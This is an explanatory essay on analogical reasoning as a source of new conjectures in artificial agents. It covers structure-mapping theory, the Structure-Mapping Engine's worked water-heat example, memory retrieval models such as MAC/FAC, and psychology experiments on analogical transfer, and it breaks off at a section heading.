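# Analogy as a source of new conjectures in artificial agents

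## What an analogy is, and how it can take the place of facts

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which one system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. A heart does not look like a pump, but it does to blood roughly what a pump does to water. Holyoak's 2005 handbook chapter, *Analogy*, traces the subject from Aristotle through the intelligence tests of the early twentieth century to the first computer programs for solving analogy problems, in the 1960s. Analogy matters for reasoning because an agent, whether a person or a program, can copy what it knows about one situation over to another. The result is a statement that the agent was never told and never observed, and that may be new but may also be false.

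A much-used example compares water with heat. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, introduced their analogy program with it, and Gentner and Forbus (2025) still explain the program the same way. A pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial. In a second scene, a metal bar runs from a cup of hot coffee to an ice cube. An agent that understands water better than heat might hold these facts:

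| Water | Heat |
|---|---|
| The pressure is higher in the beaker than in the vial. | The coffee is hotter than the ice cube. |
| Water flows from the beaker through the pipe to the vial. | Heat passes from the coffee through the bar to the ice cube. |
| The difference in pressure causes the flow. | (nothing known) |
| The beaker is wider than the vial. | (nothing known) |
| Water is a liquid and has a flat top. | Coffee is a liquid and has a flat top. |

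The agent has seen heat pass from the coffee to the ice, but it has no fact that explains why. It can conjecture, by analogy with the water column, that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

The *source* of an analogy is the better-understood case, here the water. Many psychologists call it the "base". The *target* is the case the agent wants to understand, here the heat. The *base facts* are the observed or accepted statements on which the agent built the analogy. They come from both columns, so "base" here does not mean the source. The *mapping* is the set of correspondences: water goes with heat, the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the pipe with the bar, and pressure with temperature. A *candidate inference* is a statement about the source in which the agent has substituted the corresponding elements of the target. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical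 Reasoning*, call it a "fact posited about the target", so it is proposed rather than established. A *conjecture* is any statement that someone puts forward without proof and leaves open to criticism and test. Every candidate inference is a conjecture, but many conjectures don't come from analogies.

The agent could instead pair water with coffee, since both are liquids. Falkenhainer and colleagues report that their program also finds this pairing but scores it lower, because a smaller structure of relations carries over. This preference for connected systems of relations over isolated matches is called *systematicity*. It also explains why the agent copies the causal statement and ignores the width of the beaker, which plays no part in the flow as the table describes it. If the two objects in the target differed in how much heat they can hold rather than in temperature, width would have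 an obvious counterpart, because it affects how much water a vessel holds.

### Three ways of doing without an observation

Suppose someone asks the agent what will happen once the coffee is as cold as the ice, an experiment it has never run. The analogy can make up for the missing result in three ways.

The agent can use the candidate inference as a premise, in place of an observation or a textbook law. For example, if a temperature difference drives the flow of heat, then the ice receives no more heat from the coffee once the two are at the same temperature. The deduction is the same whether the premise is based on a measurement or an analogy, so it is easy to lose track of where the premise came from, as experiments on memory suggest people do.

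It can also answer the question without any general statement about heat. It asks what water does when the pressure in the two vessels becomes equal, recalls that the water stops moving, and translates only that answer back. This is *surrogate reasoning*, in which the thinking happens in the source. Gentner's everyday example is electricity, since people often reason about current with a mental model of flowing water. Holyoak describes another model, in which electrons moving through a circuit are like passengers in a crowded subway tunnel and a resistor is like a narrow gate. In an early paper, Gentner contrasted two analogical models of simple circuits and set out to show that people's inferences vary with the model they use. An agent that reasons in the source can therefore use everything it knows about the source, but it also carries over whatever has no counterpart in the target.

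The last way is to keep only what the two cases share, which is called a *schema*. For the beaker and the coffee, the schema might be that where a path connects two places and some quantity is higher at one of them, the difference causes a flow towards the other. An agent that has this schema can apply it directly to a battery and a wire, and Falkenhainer and colleagues observe that matching a case against such an abstraction comes very close to applying a rule. A schema can apply in many fields. According to Holyoak, Darwin compared natural selection with the work of farmers who breed plants and animals, and the comparison eventually yielded a general schema of selection that people then used in economics, genetics and artificial intelligence.

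A schema can appear to have more evidence behind it than it does. In the water example, the schema about flow seems to rest on two cases, but the causal link in one was copied from the other. If the agent has discarded the cases, it can no longer tell that it has one piece of evidence rather than two.

An inference drawn from an analogy can take the place of a fact in a chain of reasoning and still be false. Gentner and Forbus say such inferences are called "candidate inferences" because they are not guaranteed to be true. The same mapping that produced the correct conjecture about temperature can produce an incorrect one. A beaker gets lighter as water drains from it, because water has weight. Applied to heat, this becomes the claim that coffee gets lighter as heat leaves it, but a sealed cup of cooling coffee loses no weight that a balance can detect. According to Gentner, people check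 whether an inference is structurally consistent, whether it contradicts what they already know about the target, and, if they have a goal, whether it is relevant to that goal. The claim about coffee can pass all of these checks if the agent has never weighed a cup.

The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished positive, negative and neutral analogies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* illustrates with billiard balls as a model of a gas. The positive analogy consists of the properties that balls and gas molecules share, such as random motion. The negative analogy consists of the properties that molecules lack, such as being coloured and shiny. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of the balls that nobody has yet classified as shared or not, and it is the source of both new predictions and mistakes.

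### When a conjecture counts as creative

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the usual definition of creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, interesting, beautiful or simple, for example. *Creativity in a Nutshell* adds that the ideas should be surprising. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that no one has had before. The conjecture about temperature is new to the agent but very old in physics. The wave theory of sound was new to everyone when a Roman engineer noticed that sound rebounds off barriers much as water waves rebound off a shore, as Holyoak recounts in The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*.

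Boden also distinguishes three ways people come up with new ideas. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas that nobody had directly linked, and Boden places analogy here. *Exploratory* creativity works within an accepted style or theory to find out what its rules allow, as most professional scientists and artists do most of the time. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the rules. Chemists who assumed that every organic molecule was an open string of carbon atoms could not have described benzene as a ring. August Kekulé dropped that assumption, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry. The heat conjecture is a modest case of combination under this scheme. An agent that goes on to form a general concept of flow driven by a difference has arguably done something closer to transformation, since it can now state things it previously had no terms for.

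Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three kinds for a computer. A program can easily produce new combinations forever, but producing mostly valuable ones takes a broad knowledge of the world, which no program had in 2009. Large language models have since narrowed that gap a great deal, though producing combinations is still a separate task from discarding the bad ones.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, in *Towards a Computational Theory of Epistemic Creativity*, treat analogy as the elementary act from which the creation of knowledge starts. They define a list of expressions S = (s₁, …, sₖ) as analogous to another list T = (t₁, …, tₖ) if some predicate P is true of both lists and, for every i, some similarity relation Rᵢ holds between sᵢ and tᵢ. To solve an analogy is to find P and the relations. In their example, the task is to find an animal that is to the desert as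 the shark is to the ocean. "Camel" works because the predicate P, "x lives in y", is true of both pairs, shark and camel are both animals, and ocean and desert are both environments. P is the conjecture, and its explanation consists of the similarity relations and the facts that P holds for both lists.

The demand for an explanation is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives the solver something to compare. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prefer "desert lion" to "camel" because sharks and lions are also both predators, and each further similarity makes the answer harder to swap for another. They borrow this "hard to vary" test from the physicist David Deutsch. They also use the example to distinguish creative computation from ordinary computation, such as squaring a number, where the result doesn't depend on what else the computer has stored. The answer to the shark question depends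 on what the solver knows and need not be unique. A child may have no answer, and an entomologist may offer a Saharan ant.

The definition fits the water example less well. It requires P to hold in both cases, so the solver discovers which relation the cases share. The agent with the coffee copies the causal relation because it does not know that the relation holds for heat. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen remark that finding a parallel theory leads one to expect the relations of one theory to hold in the other, but their formal definition omits that step. Counting similarities also differs from systematicity, which would give little credit to a shared trait that connects to nothing else.

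### Conjecture and criticism

Statements copied by analogy can be false, so there has to be a way to detect the false ones. The philosopher of science Karl Popper built his account of knowledge around this need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his scheme as P₁ → TT → EE → P₂, in which an initial problem (P₁) leads to a tentative theory (TT), then to attempts at error elimination (EE), and then to the new problems that come out of the criticism (P₂). The scheme relies on eliminating errors because no number of observations can verify a universal statement, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. Popper called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", though it remains a conjecture. He accepted that in practice a single conflicting result seldom refutes a theory, because the observation may itself be wrong.

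In the heat example, P₁ is the question of why heat passes from the coffee to the ice. The tentative theory is that differences in temperature cause heat to flow from hotter to colder bodies through whatever connects them. To criticise the theory, the agent deduces a prediction it can check. If the agent replaces the coffee with a block colder than the ice, heat should flow the other way and the ice should get colder. If the theory survives, the agent soon faces the new problem of why a wooden rod carries heat so much more slowly than a metal one. The water case may help again, since a narrow pipe slows the flow of water.

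Popper held that the act of conceiving a tentative theory neither calls for logical analysis nor allows it, and he left the matter to psychology. For decades, many philosophers followed him in separating the generation of a hypothesis from its assessment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interest in generation revived in the 1970s among philosophers who saw discovery as a kind of reasoning that people can analyse and improve, even though it guarantees nothing. Analogy programs lend this view some support, because they turn one way of reaching a new hypothesis into a procedure that anyone can inspect.

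Generating a hypothesis is still a separate achievement from selecting one. An agent generates a hypothesis when it arrives at a statement that was not among its options, and selects one when it chooses among existing options. It may select in order to decide what to test or what to believe. Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of biology, called the first kind of appraisal "weak" and the second "strong". When the analogy program ranks the mapping from water to heat above the mapping from water to coffee, it makes a weak evaluation. The score is a reason to look at the temperature conjecture first, but it is not evidence of how heat behaves. The distinction between generating and selecting also affects how we interpret test results. A multiple-choice analogy problem measures selection, because the person who wrote the test generated the answers.

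The process has seven steps. The agent *retrieves* a source from memory, *maps* it onto the target, and *projects* statements across. It *uses* those statements in reasoning or action, *tests* them against the target, and *revises* the mapping or the statements when a test fails. Finally, it may *abstract* a schema from the cases. Reasoning does not always follow this order, and a failed test can send the agent back to look for a different source. The 1989 program by Falkenhainer and colleagues only mapped, projected, and gave each mapping a structural score. Its users supplied the descriptions of both source and target, so a person had already chosen to compare heat with water.

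## How a useful source is found in memory

An agent working alone has to find its own source, which means recalling the water while thinking about the coffee. It cannot copy statements from a source it doesn't recall. Experiments since 1980 show that people often fail to think of a good source that they know and could use.

### The general and the tumour

Most of these experiments use a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that only the tumour receives the full dose. Few people think of this; in Duncker's own study 2 of 42 did, both after prompting from the experimenter.

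Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story as a source for this target. A general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, timed to reach the fortress together. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour.

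People can use the story when someone tells them to. All ten students who read it and were told it might be a hint proposed the converging rays, while none of the ten students without a story did. Ten others read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested operating or pushing a tube through the stomach wall, although an operation is impossible in the puzzle. A source can also lead people to propose fewer other solutions. In a larger experiment, students with the original story offered an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students with no story.

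Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would think of the story unaided. Students memorised it along with two unrelated stories, in what they took to be a memory test, and then tried the radiation puzzle. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the converging rays. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 did, but 2 of them gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the general's story about equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

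More students solved the puzzle when the general's story was the only one they had to memorise. Of these students, 41% solved it before any hint and 76% had solved it by the end, compared with about 10% of students who never saw the story. Starting on the puzzle before reading the story made no difference. Many students read, memorised and recalled the solution to a problem they were already working on without noticing.

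Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, looked for ways to help students solve a puzzle by analogy with a story. Asking students to summarise the story, telling them the underlying principle and showing them a diagram of it all had little effect. Giving them two stories with the same structure and asking how they were alike worked much better. The second story was about a fire chief who has a circle of neighbours throw their buckets of water at a blaze all at once. Comparing the stories often led students to form a schema of the shared structure, and the better the schema, the more likely they were to solve the puzzle.

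Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, checked whether the benefit came from the second story or from the comparison, and whether it lasted:

| What students did before the puzzle | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Read one relevant and one unrelated story | 25% | 30% |
| Read two relevant stories | 16% | 74% |
| Read and compared two relevant stories | 47% | 68% |
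| The same, then about 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| The same, then a week's delay | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories helped students think of them unprompted, but only if the puzzle followed immediately. When students first spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, they solved the puzzle before a hint no more often than the 10% or so expected of people who have read no story. Most of them still solved it after the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak did get unprompted solutions after a week, but they needed three stories, detailed questions about what the stories had in common, and a puzzle reworded to emphasise the shared feature. A schema formed by comparing two cases once is therefore also hard to retrieve later without a hint.

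### What brings a source to mind

The general's story shares almost no objects with the tumour puzzle. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) used two problems with more in common. Some students had read the tumour puzzle and its solution in their psychology textbook. Three to seven days later, they had to work out how to use a laser to repair the broken filament of a sealed light bulb. A beam strong enough to fuse the filament would shatter the glass. Without a hint, 81% proposed using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of students whose textbook did not include the puzzle.

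A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, but the light-bulb story also matches the radiation puzzle more closely in structure, because both have a target inside a fragile container. To separate the two kinds of similarity, Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of the story and used them as sources for the puzzle. The tool was either a laser or ultrasound, which is a surface difference. The obstacle was either fragile glass or the lack of a powerful enough machine, which is a structural difference because only the fragile glass makes it necessary to use several directions.

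| Version of the story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, both kinds of similarity mattered about equally. Once students knew the story was relevant, the choice of tool made no reliable difference, but the obstacle still did. Surface similarity therefore affects whether a person thinks of a source much more than whether the source is useful. This is a difficulty for an agent looking for new ideas, because the sources that nobody has yet applied to a problem are likely to look unlike it.

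Psychologists disagree about whether shared structure can bring a source to mind when nothing on the surface matches. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996), in *Remote analogical reminding*, describe the opposing view of Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, who argued in 1993 that surface cues largely control access to memory and that people respond to structure later, when they map one case onto another.

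To test this, Wharton and colleagues had students study short stories and later report which ones a new story reminded them of. In one studied story, a student rejected by Yale says that people from Ivy League schools are pretentious. In another, a gymnast who fails to make the team concludes that he lacks talent. In the new story, a unicorn that cannot swim across a river decides that there is probably nothing worthwhile on the other side. This story shares the "sour grapes" theme of the Yale story, but its characters and setting are no closer to one studied story than to the other.

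Students thought of the story with the matching theme more often than the one without. In one experiment this held even after a week, though the advantage seemed to shrink with time. Students might have recalled both stories and reported only the better match, so Wharton and colleagues told one group to write down the first two stories that came to mind, and the matching story still tended to come first.

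These experiments show that remote structural similarity has some effect on memory, but they support much of what Gentner and colleagues had argued. Stories about a similar situation came to mind about twice as often as remote ones. In the first experiment, a story with a similar situation and the wrong theme could be more than twice as likely to come to mind as a remote story with the right theme, although people had judged the remote story to be at least as similar. The task made remembering easier than usual, because it asked people what they were reminded of and used everyday social themes that every student understands. Wharton and colleagues expected no effect if the themes had come from physics or law.

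Cushen (2012), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, notes that the lack of spontaneous transfer in the laboratory fits poorly with the common belief that analogy drives creative problem solving. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings of molecular biology laboratories and found that the scientists often used analogies without an experimenter prompting them, which makes the mismatch look worse. However, most of their sources came from nearby parts of biology, such as a similar gene in another organism, and they used distant sources mainly to explain things to each other. Nearby sources share surface features with the target, so Holyoak and Koh's results suggest that scientists should recall them easily. Scientists, as experts, are also better than novices at picking out the causally important features of a problem, and they can use those features to search memory.

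### A cheap search followed by a careful one

A program could avoid the problem by matching the target against every case in memory, but detailed structural matching is too slow for a large memory. MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), which Forbus, Gentner and Law published in 1995, addresses this by working in two stages.

For every stored case, the program keeps a *content vector*, which is a list of how many times each property and relation occurs in the description. The vector leaves out what is connected to what, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same one. In the first stage, the program compares the target's vector t with the vector m of every case in memory by multiplying the matching counts and adding up the results:

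score = t₁m₁ + t₂m₂ + … + tₙmₙ

The first stage keeps the case with the highest score and any others that score within 10% of it. The second stage runs the 1989 structural matching program on these few cases.

A search of memory can miss the best source, as in this invented example with three stored cases. Suppose the description of the radiation puzzle contains the labels *doctor*, *patient*, *tumour*, *ray*, *surround* and *prevent* once each, and *destroy* twice, because strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the tissue. Each stored case contains the labels listed beside it once, along with others that are not in the puzzle.

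| Stored case | Labels in common with the puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor destroys a patient's skin tumour with one strong ray | doctor, patient, tumour, ray, destroy | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| The general captures the fortress | surround, destroy, prevent | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| A doctor X-rays a patient's wrist | doctor, patient, ray | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

A case needs a score of at least 5.4 to reach the second stage, and only the skin tumour case does. The treatment in that case is one strong ray, which the puzzle rules out. The general's story is the only one in which the danger of using full force prevents the obvious plan. A structural matcher would have found that connection, but the story never reaches it. The scores also depend on wording. If the general had "destroyed" the fortress instead of capturing it, the story would score 6, although his tactic would be no more useful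 to the doctor.

Wharton and colleagues point out that MAC/FAC can retrieve only cases that explicitly share some meaning with the target, although that meaning can be an abstract theme. The text of their own stories had no such overlap. Readers had to work out that the unicorn was making excuses. A memory model therefore also needs to explain how people understand a story and what they add to it before they store it.

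### Other ways to search

O'Donoghue and Keane (2012), in *A Creative Analogy Machine*, object that searching by meaning rules out the surprising sources a creative agent most needs. At this stage, their program, Kilaza, searches instead by the shape of the relational graph, in which objects are points and relations are the links between them. It describes each case by a list of numbers, such as its number of object references, relations, and relations that connect other relations. These numbers place the case at a point in a "structure space", and the program retrieves cases near the target. It also shifts the centre of the search slightly towards richer descriptions, because a useful source should contain something the target lacks.

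In one test, the target described what the physicist Ernest Rutherford might have known about the atom before comparing it with the solar system. It included only two facts, that the nucleus is heavier than the electron and that the nucleus attracts the electron. Kilaza searched 158 stored cases, including the solar system, professions such as butcher and priest, and sports such as golf. O'Donoghue and Keane report that it rediscovered the solar system analogy and all the other famous analogies they tried.

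Rediscovery is easier than discovery, since the researchers had made sure the right source was in memory. Shape is also a weak clue on its own. Many unrelated cases contain two relations and four references to objects, so a search by shape leaves more bad candidates for the later stages to reject. In the invented memory above, such a search would no longer rank the general lower for not being a doctor, but it would not rank a recipe of the same shape lower either.

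Another approach is to change what the agent searches with. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) asked people to compare two analogous examples of negotiations while trying to recall a similar case. This helped them retrieve memories with the same structure from their own lives and from material they had studied in the experiment. The comparison produces a schema with fewer misleading details, which makes a better search term than either example. Because people make the comparison at recall, it can help them retrieve memories they stored long before they had reason to notice the structure. An agent stuck on one problem could do the same by finding a second problem like it, even an unsolved one, and searching with what the two have in common.

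Jacob Cannell's *Analogical Reasoning and Creativity* (2015) describes the hippocampus as the brain's associative database and search engine. It receives a summary of current activity from the cortex, compresses it into something like a compact key, and looks for stored patterns that match. A good match reactivates the parts of the cortex that formed the original memory. Cannell considers this linking of a present state with a past one the essence of creative insight.

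On this account, an agent's creativity depends partly on how strictly it searches memory. A strict search returns only safe associations and misses many useful ones. Loosening it returns more of the useful ones, along with many bad ones. MAC/FAC's 10% margin is one such setting. A wide enough margin would include the general's story, but in a large memory it would also include a great many useless cases. Cannell also recommends learning about unusual combinations of fields, since people who know only what their colleagues know will tend to make the same connections. The essay's examples, including Einstein's years at the patent office and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's early study of psychology, are of people already known to have succeeded, so they illustrate the advice without testing it. The experiments with the general's story suggest that varied knowledge is not enough, since the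 students had the relevant knowledge and did not use it.

### Whether distant sources give more creative ideas

The evidence that distant sources are worth seeking is mixed. Chan and Schunn (2014), in *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation*, list five studies in which distant analogies led people to produce more novel ideas than near analogies or none, and three that failed to replicate the result. Most such studies give people an analogy and examine their final designs, so they don't show how people got from one to the other. One popular explanation for the benefit is that a distant source lets the thinker jump to a remote part of the space of possible ideas.

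Chan and Schunn tested this explanation on recordings of ten professionals designing a hand-held printer for children. Over two meetings totaling a little more than three hours, the team used 144 analogies and proposed 217 solutions to 42 smaller problems, such as how to keep the print head level in a child's unsteady hand. The researchers classed 84% of the analogies as distant, meaning that the source had nothing to do with printing or producing graphics. Engineering students then rated how differently the solutions to each problem worked.

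Chan and Schunn studied a single design team and found that ideas following distant analogies differed less than usual from the ideas just before them. If distant analogies caused jumps, those ideas should have differed more. The team also produced ideas faster after distant analogies, so Chan and Schunn suggest that novelty may come from exploring one area deeply, in many small steps. They did not control when the analogies occurred, so the designers may have used them when they were already refining an idea. There were also too few near analogies for a useful comparison with distant ones.

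Distant analogies may also change how people think afterwards. Holyoak, Ichien and Lu (2023), in *Analogy and the Generation of Ideas*, review experiments on this, beginning with one by Vendetti, Wu and Holyoak in 2014. Some participants completed near analogies, such as "blindness is to sight as deafness is to hearing", and others completed distant ones, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to money". All of them then matched objects between unrelated pictures. Those who had completed distant analogies by supplying the last word were more likely to match objects by role in the scene than by appearance. Completing near analogies did not have this effect, and neither did judging whether a finished analogy was valid.

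Later experiments with the same word problems found effects on other tasks. In one of them, by Goldwater and Jamrozik in 2019, completing distant analogies made people better at retrieving analogous cases later, which the students with the general's story had failed to do. The evidence for an effect on creativity is more indirect, because these experiments measured reasoning, memory and attention to relations. Holyoak and colleagues say only that the resulting frame of mind might plausibly support creative thinking.

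## How two cases are matched and a conjecture is copied across

An agent has to work out which parts of two cases correspond before it can copy anything from one to the other. The most influential account of how people do this is *structure-mapping theory*, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. Falkenhainer and colleagues wrote a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), to simulate it.

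### The rules of a mapping

The theory applies to descriptions made up of statements. *Objects* are things such as the beaker and the vial. An *attribute* describes a single object, as in LIQUID(water). A *relation* connects two or more things, so FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) means that water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe. A *function* such as PRESSURE(beaker) refers to a quantity. A *higher-order relation* connects whole statements, such as CAUSE, which can link a difference in pressure to the flow it produces. SME treats all these words as labels, with no understanding of pressure or causes, and compares only how they fit together.

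A mapping has to satisfy two rules. *One-to-one correspondence* means that each element of one case matches at most one element of the other. *Parallel connectivity* means that if two statements match, the things they are about must also match, in the same order. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both rules with the sentences "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky". If the two chases match, Fido must match Fluffy, and Fluffy must match Squeaky. Fluffy in the first sentence then can't also match Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal, because each element can have only one match.

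In the original program, relations match only if they have the same label, but objects and functions with different labels can match, so pressure can correspond to temperature. Attributes matter little unless they belong to a larger structure. Among the mappings these rules allow, systematicity favours those in which higher-order relations connect the matching statements.

People also judge analogies mainly by their relations. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) found this in *Relations, Objects, and the Composition of Analogies*, where participants judged whether pairs of sentences that differed in their objects or their relations were analogous. Participants often accepted relations that overlapped in meaning without being synonyms, but took longer to do so, which suggests that people match relations more flexibly than a strict comparison of labels would allow.

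### The water and heat example, step by step

The program received these descriptions, which the researchers had prepared by hand:

| Water (source) | Heat (target) |
|---|---|
| CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |
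| FLAT-TOP(water) | FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

SME begins by listing every *match hypothesis*, a possible match between one item in the source and one in the target. It pairs statements that have the same label, then pairs whatever those statements are about. The temperature comparison matches both the pressure comparison and the diameter comparison, because all three use GREATER. The two flows also match, as do the two LIQUID statements and the two FLAT-TOP statements. From these five matches, SME derives four more between functions and five between objects, making 14 in all. CAUSE has no match because the target contains no causal statement.

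Many of the 14 matches contradict each other. For example, matching the flows pairs water with heat, while matching the LIQUID statements pairs water with coffee. SME records these conflicts and groups the matches into internally consistent clusters. Each cluster consists of a matched statement and everything beneath it, so there is one cluster each for pressure, diameter, flow, and each of the two attributes.

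SME then merges compatible clusters into *global mappings*, starting with clusters that belong to the same larger statement in the source. The CAUSE statement about water contains both the pressure comparison and the flow, so SME joins those two clusters. The diameter cluster can't join them, because the temperature comparison would then correspond to both the pressure comparison and the diameter comparison. The diameter cluster is compatible with the flow cluster alone, but SME has already joined the flow cluster to the pressure cluster. The two attribute clusters both pair water with coffee, so SME merges them.

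The result is three rival mappings, which SME scores. Matches between statements or functions get some initial credit, including 0.5 for two statements with the same label, while matches between objects start with none. Each match then passes 80% of its score down to the matches beneath it. If a match receives credits a and b from two places, its score is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The winning mapping contains eight matches:

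| Match | Score |
|---|---|
| Pressure comparison and temperature comparison | 0.650 |
| Flow of water and flow of heat | 0.790 |
| Pressure of the beaker and temperature of the coffee | 0.712 |
| Pressure of the vial and temperature of the ice cube | 0.712 |
| Beaker and coffee | 0.932 |
| Vial and ice cube | 0.932 |
| Water and heat | 0.632 |
| Pipe and bar | 0.632 |
| **Total** | **5.99** |

The match between water and heat scores 0.632 because the flow match above it passes down 80% of its 0.79. The match between the beaker and coffee scores higher because it receives 0.632 from the flow match, 0.57 from the pressure match and 0.57 from the diameter match, which combine to give 1 − 0.368 × 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.932. The diameter match contributes even though it is not part of the winning mapping. SME implements systematicity by passing scores down in this way. The mapping based on diameter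 scores 3.94, and the one that pairs water with coffee scores 2.44.

### What SME copies and what it leaves behind

SME next looks for statements in the source that have no match themselves but contain a matched statement. In the winning mapping, CAUSE is the only one. The program copies it and replaces pressure with temperature, the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, water with heat, and the pipe with the bar:

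| | Statement |
|---|---|
| Source | CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)) |
| Candidate inference | CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)) |

In English, the greater temperature of the coffee causes the flow of heat. Only the causal link is new.

In the winning mapping, SME does not infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube, although the same substitution would turn the statement about diameters into that claim. SME copies a statement only if it contains one of the matched relations. The diameter comparison contains matched objects, the beaker and the vial, but neither the pressure comparison nor the flow. The mapping that pairs diameter with temperature produces no inferences, because nothing in the source depends on the diameters.

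SME can also copy a statement about an object that has no counterpart in the target. Suppose the agent knew that the coffee was hotter than the ice but had never noticed any flow of heat. The pressure comparison would still match the temperature comparison, so SME would copy the CAUSE statement and the flow inside it. That flow involves water and a pipe, which have no counterparts in the target, so SME replaces them with two hypothetical entities, which we can read as "something like water" and "something like a pipe". The candidate inference is that the difference in temperature causes something to flow from the coffee to the ice through some channel.

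A conjecture of this kind asserts that something exists. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, give the example of caloric, a fluid that scientists once posited when they compared heat to water, and which turned out not to exist. SME has almost no protection against such mistakes, since it leaves testing to other programs. It does reject an inference that reverses a known statement. For example, if the target already includes the statement that the sun has more mass than a planet, SME will not infer that the planet has more mass than the sun.

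### Which inferences people make

*Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997) calls the general procedure *copying with substitution and generation*. The agent copies statements from the source, substitutes corresponding elements where it has them, and generates new elements where it doesn't. Without restrictions, this procedure produces far too many inferences. For example, if an English department corresponds to a computer science department, the agent could infer that the computer scientists read a lot of Chaucer. SME follows the same procedure but copies only statements connected to relations that already match.

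Markman ran four experiments to see whether people restrict themselves in the same way. Participants read about a college dean moving to a new university. The descriptions of departments at the old university included causes and their effects. For example, the English faculty had so many research grants that the department could hire a research assistant for each of them, and they quarrelled so much that they avoided their offices. The descriptions of departments at the new university gave only causes, such as computer scientists with large grants. Participants used the dean's experience to predict what might happen there.

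Markman divided the predictions into effects of the same cause at the old university, other facts about the old university, and ideas that came from neither description. The table shows the average number of each per question.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Effects of the same cause | Other facts about the old university | Other ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
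| 2 (two possible effects for each cause) | 60 | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 3 (effects similar or opposite in tone) | 47 | 1.45 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3a (old descriptions taken away) | 78 | 1.41 | 0.36 | 1.02 |

People strongly preferred to copy facts connected to a matching cause. In Experiment 1, each question had only one such fact and five unconnected ones, so copying at random would have favoured the unconnected facts by five to one. An earlier study by Clement and Gentner, which Markman also reports, found a similar preference when people could make only one prediction. But people also drew on ideas from outside the analogy. In Experiment 1, they made about as many predictions that appeared in neither description as predictions from the matching cause.

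Experiment 3a also tested whether a match between two departments is enough to make people copy unrelated facts. Markman added a sentence saying that the new computer science faculty were socially active, like the old English faculty. Of the 78 participants, 66 said that the two departments corresponded. But when participants predicted the effects of the computer scientists' research funding, they made only 10 predictions based on the English department. Similarly, SME doesn't copy the beaker's diameter, even though the beaker has a counterpart.

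The experiments also tested the one-to-one rule. Markman gave some participants departments that matched two old departments equally well. These participants noticed, naming an average of 1.41 corresponding departments in Experiment 1, compared with 1.06 for participants whose departments had one clear match. An agent that accepted both matches could confuse them and infer that the computer scientists' grants would let the *music* faculty hire assistants. ACME, a 1989 program by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard in which the one-to-one rule is a preference, can make such mixed inferences. None of Markman's participants made one, which supports the strict rule. However, each question named the department it was about, which may have discouraged people from switching to another.

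### Matching with a limited working memory

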